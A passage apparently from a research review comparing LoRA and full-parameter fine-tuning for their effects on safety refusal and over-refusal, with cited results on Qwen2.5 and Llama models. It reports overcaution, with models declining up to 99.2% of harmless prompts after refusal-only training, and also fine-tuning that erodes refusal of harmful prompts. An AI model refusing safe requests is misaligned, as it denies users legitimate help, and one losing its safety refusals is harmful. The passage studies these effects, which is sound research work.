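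Either method might stop knowledge tuning from strengthening the features behind over-refusal. However, Son and colleagues found that abstention and safety refusal share part of their internal signal, so protecting that signal might also prevent a model from learning to abstain. In safety tuning, the same restriction would block some of the intended change. Neither group's main results include safe requests that sound harmful, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

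### LoRA tested on harmful and harmless prompts

In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 GSM8K maths problems with LoRA at rank 16. They tested it on 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones, including all 250 safe prompts from XSTest. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

The study also tested different ways of weighting the words in the training replies. In ordinary training, every word counts equally, so the final answer to a maths problem gets only about 5% of the weight and the worked solution gets the rest. One alternative gives each part half the weight, and another gives the answer more than half.

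| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful declined | Harmless declined | Difference | Maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.5% | 19.8% | 75.7 | 58.2% |
| LoRA, ordinary weighting | 81.0% | 7.3% | 73.7 | 68.4% |
| LoRA, equal weight | 85.7% | 10.2% | 75.5 | 67.4% |
| LoRA, more weight on answer | 89.2% | 11.3% | 77.9 | 64.8% |

With ordinary weighting, LoRA reduced safety refusal by 14.5 points and over-refusal by 12.5 points. The difference between the two rates hardly changed, so the model had mostly become more willing to answer in general. Testing only harmful or only harmless prompts would have shown a loss of safety or an improvement, respectively.

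Every run used the same rank, but changing the weighting alone changed how much safety refusal remained. Giving more weight to the answer also made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, though the model solved fewer maths problems. The choice of data had an even larger effect. With the same training recipe, Llama-3.2-3B declined 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on GSM8K but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca. Heimann and Jacob did not repeat these runs with full-parameter training, so the results don't show whether LoRA changed refusal less than full-parameter training would have.

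Their result also shows how spillover can go unnoticed without a control copy trained on ordinary data. The maths examples contained neither safety refusals nor abstentions, but after training on them the model refused harmless prompts less than half as often. If ordinary fine-tuning lowers over-refusal by 12 percentage points and the "I don't know" replies in a training set raise it by 12, comparing the model before and after training would show no spillover.

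### LoRA does not prevent over-refusal

Some of the clearest examples of over-refusal come from models trained with LoRA, including those of Bianchi and colleagues. Kim and Kim also used LoRA, at rank 64 in every linear layer, with the original weights stored at reduced precision. Their models still refused many safe XSTest prompts. The rank was always the same, but the number of prompts refused depended heavily on the wording of the training refusals.

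In a more extreme case, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026, *C-ΔΘ*) used rank-32 LoRA to train six chat models on refusals in five categories of harm, with no contrast examples. The models declined between 0.4% and 1.4% of harmless prompts before training, and between 18.6% and 99.2% after. The earlier training-loss calculation predicts blanket refusal when all the training replies are refusals, and a low-rank update can evidently be enough to produce it. Contrast examples address this problem more directly than a low rank does.

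Kasliwal and colleagues propose estimating which internal components most affect whether a model refuses, then restricting the update to those components, which changes fewer than 5% of the weights. According to the paper's summary, the edited models refused 0.6% to 12.8% of harmless prompts and 14.2% to 92.8% of harmful ones.

A similar edit to the same type of layer, made without selecting components, tested whether the choice of weights mattered. For crime-related requests in Llama-3.1-8B, selecting components cut refusals of harmless prompts from 15.4% to 2.6%, with little change in refusals of harmful ones (86.0% and 83.6%). For hate-related requests, the refusal rate for harmless prompts was almost the same without selection (0.8%) and with it (1.0%).

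The comparison also favoured the new method. Kasliwal and colleagues chose the strength of their own edits so that the model declined no more than a set share of harmless prompts, usually 10%. They tuned the competing methods only on harmful prompts, so the extra check may explain some of the difference. The harmless prompts were probably also easy, since the original models declined only about 1% of them. Refusal rates on XSTest could be much higher.

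### Comparing low-rank and full-parameter training directly

These experiments show that LoRA can cause severe over-refusal, but none of them tested whether full-parameter training on the same refusals would cause more.

Brahman and colleagues, who created CoCoNot, come closer to a direct comparison. They reported in 2024 that directly fine-tuning instruction-tuned models on noncompliance could cause over-refusal and reduce general ability, while low-rank adapters gave a good balance between noncompliance and other abilities. This supports the hypothesis, though the balance could improve just because the model keeps more of its general ability, even if it still declines too many safe requests. The result also seems to conflict with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that LoRA lost its advantage in instruction-tuned models. The two projects used different data and measured different abilities,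 so both findings could be correct.

Son and colleagues used full-parameter training throughout, so their results don't show whether LoRA would have reduced the spillover. Repeating their knowledge tuning with LoRA would be a useful test, because the full-parameter version made Llama decline far more safe XSTest prompts. If the LoRA version learns to abstain equally well on questions the original model got wrong, the hypothesis predicts a smaller rise in refusals of safe prompts. A similar rise would suggest that the training examples matter more than the number of weights that training can change.
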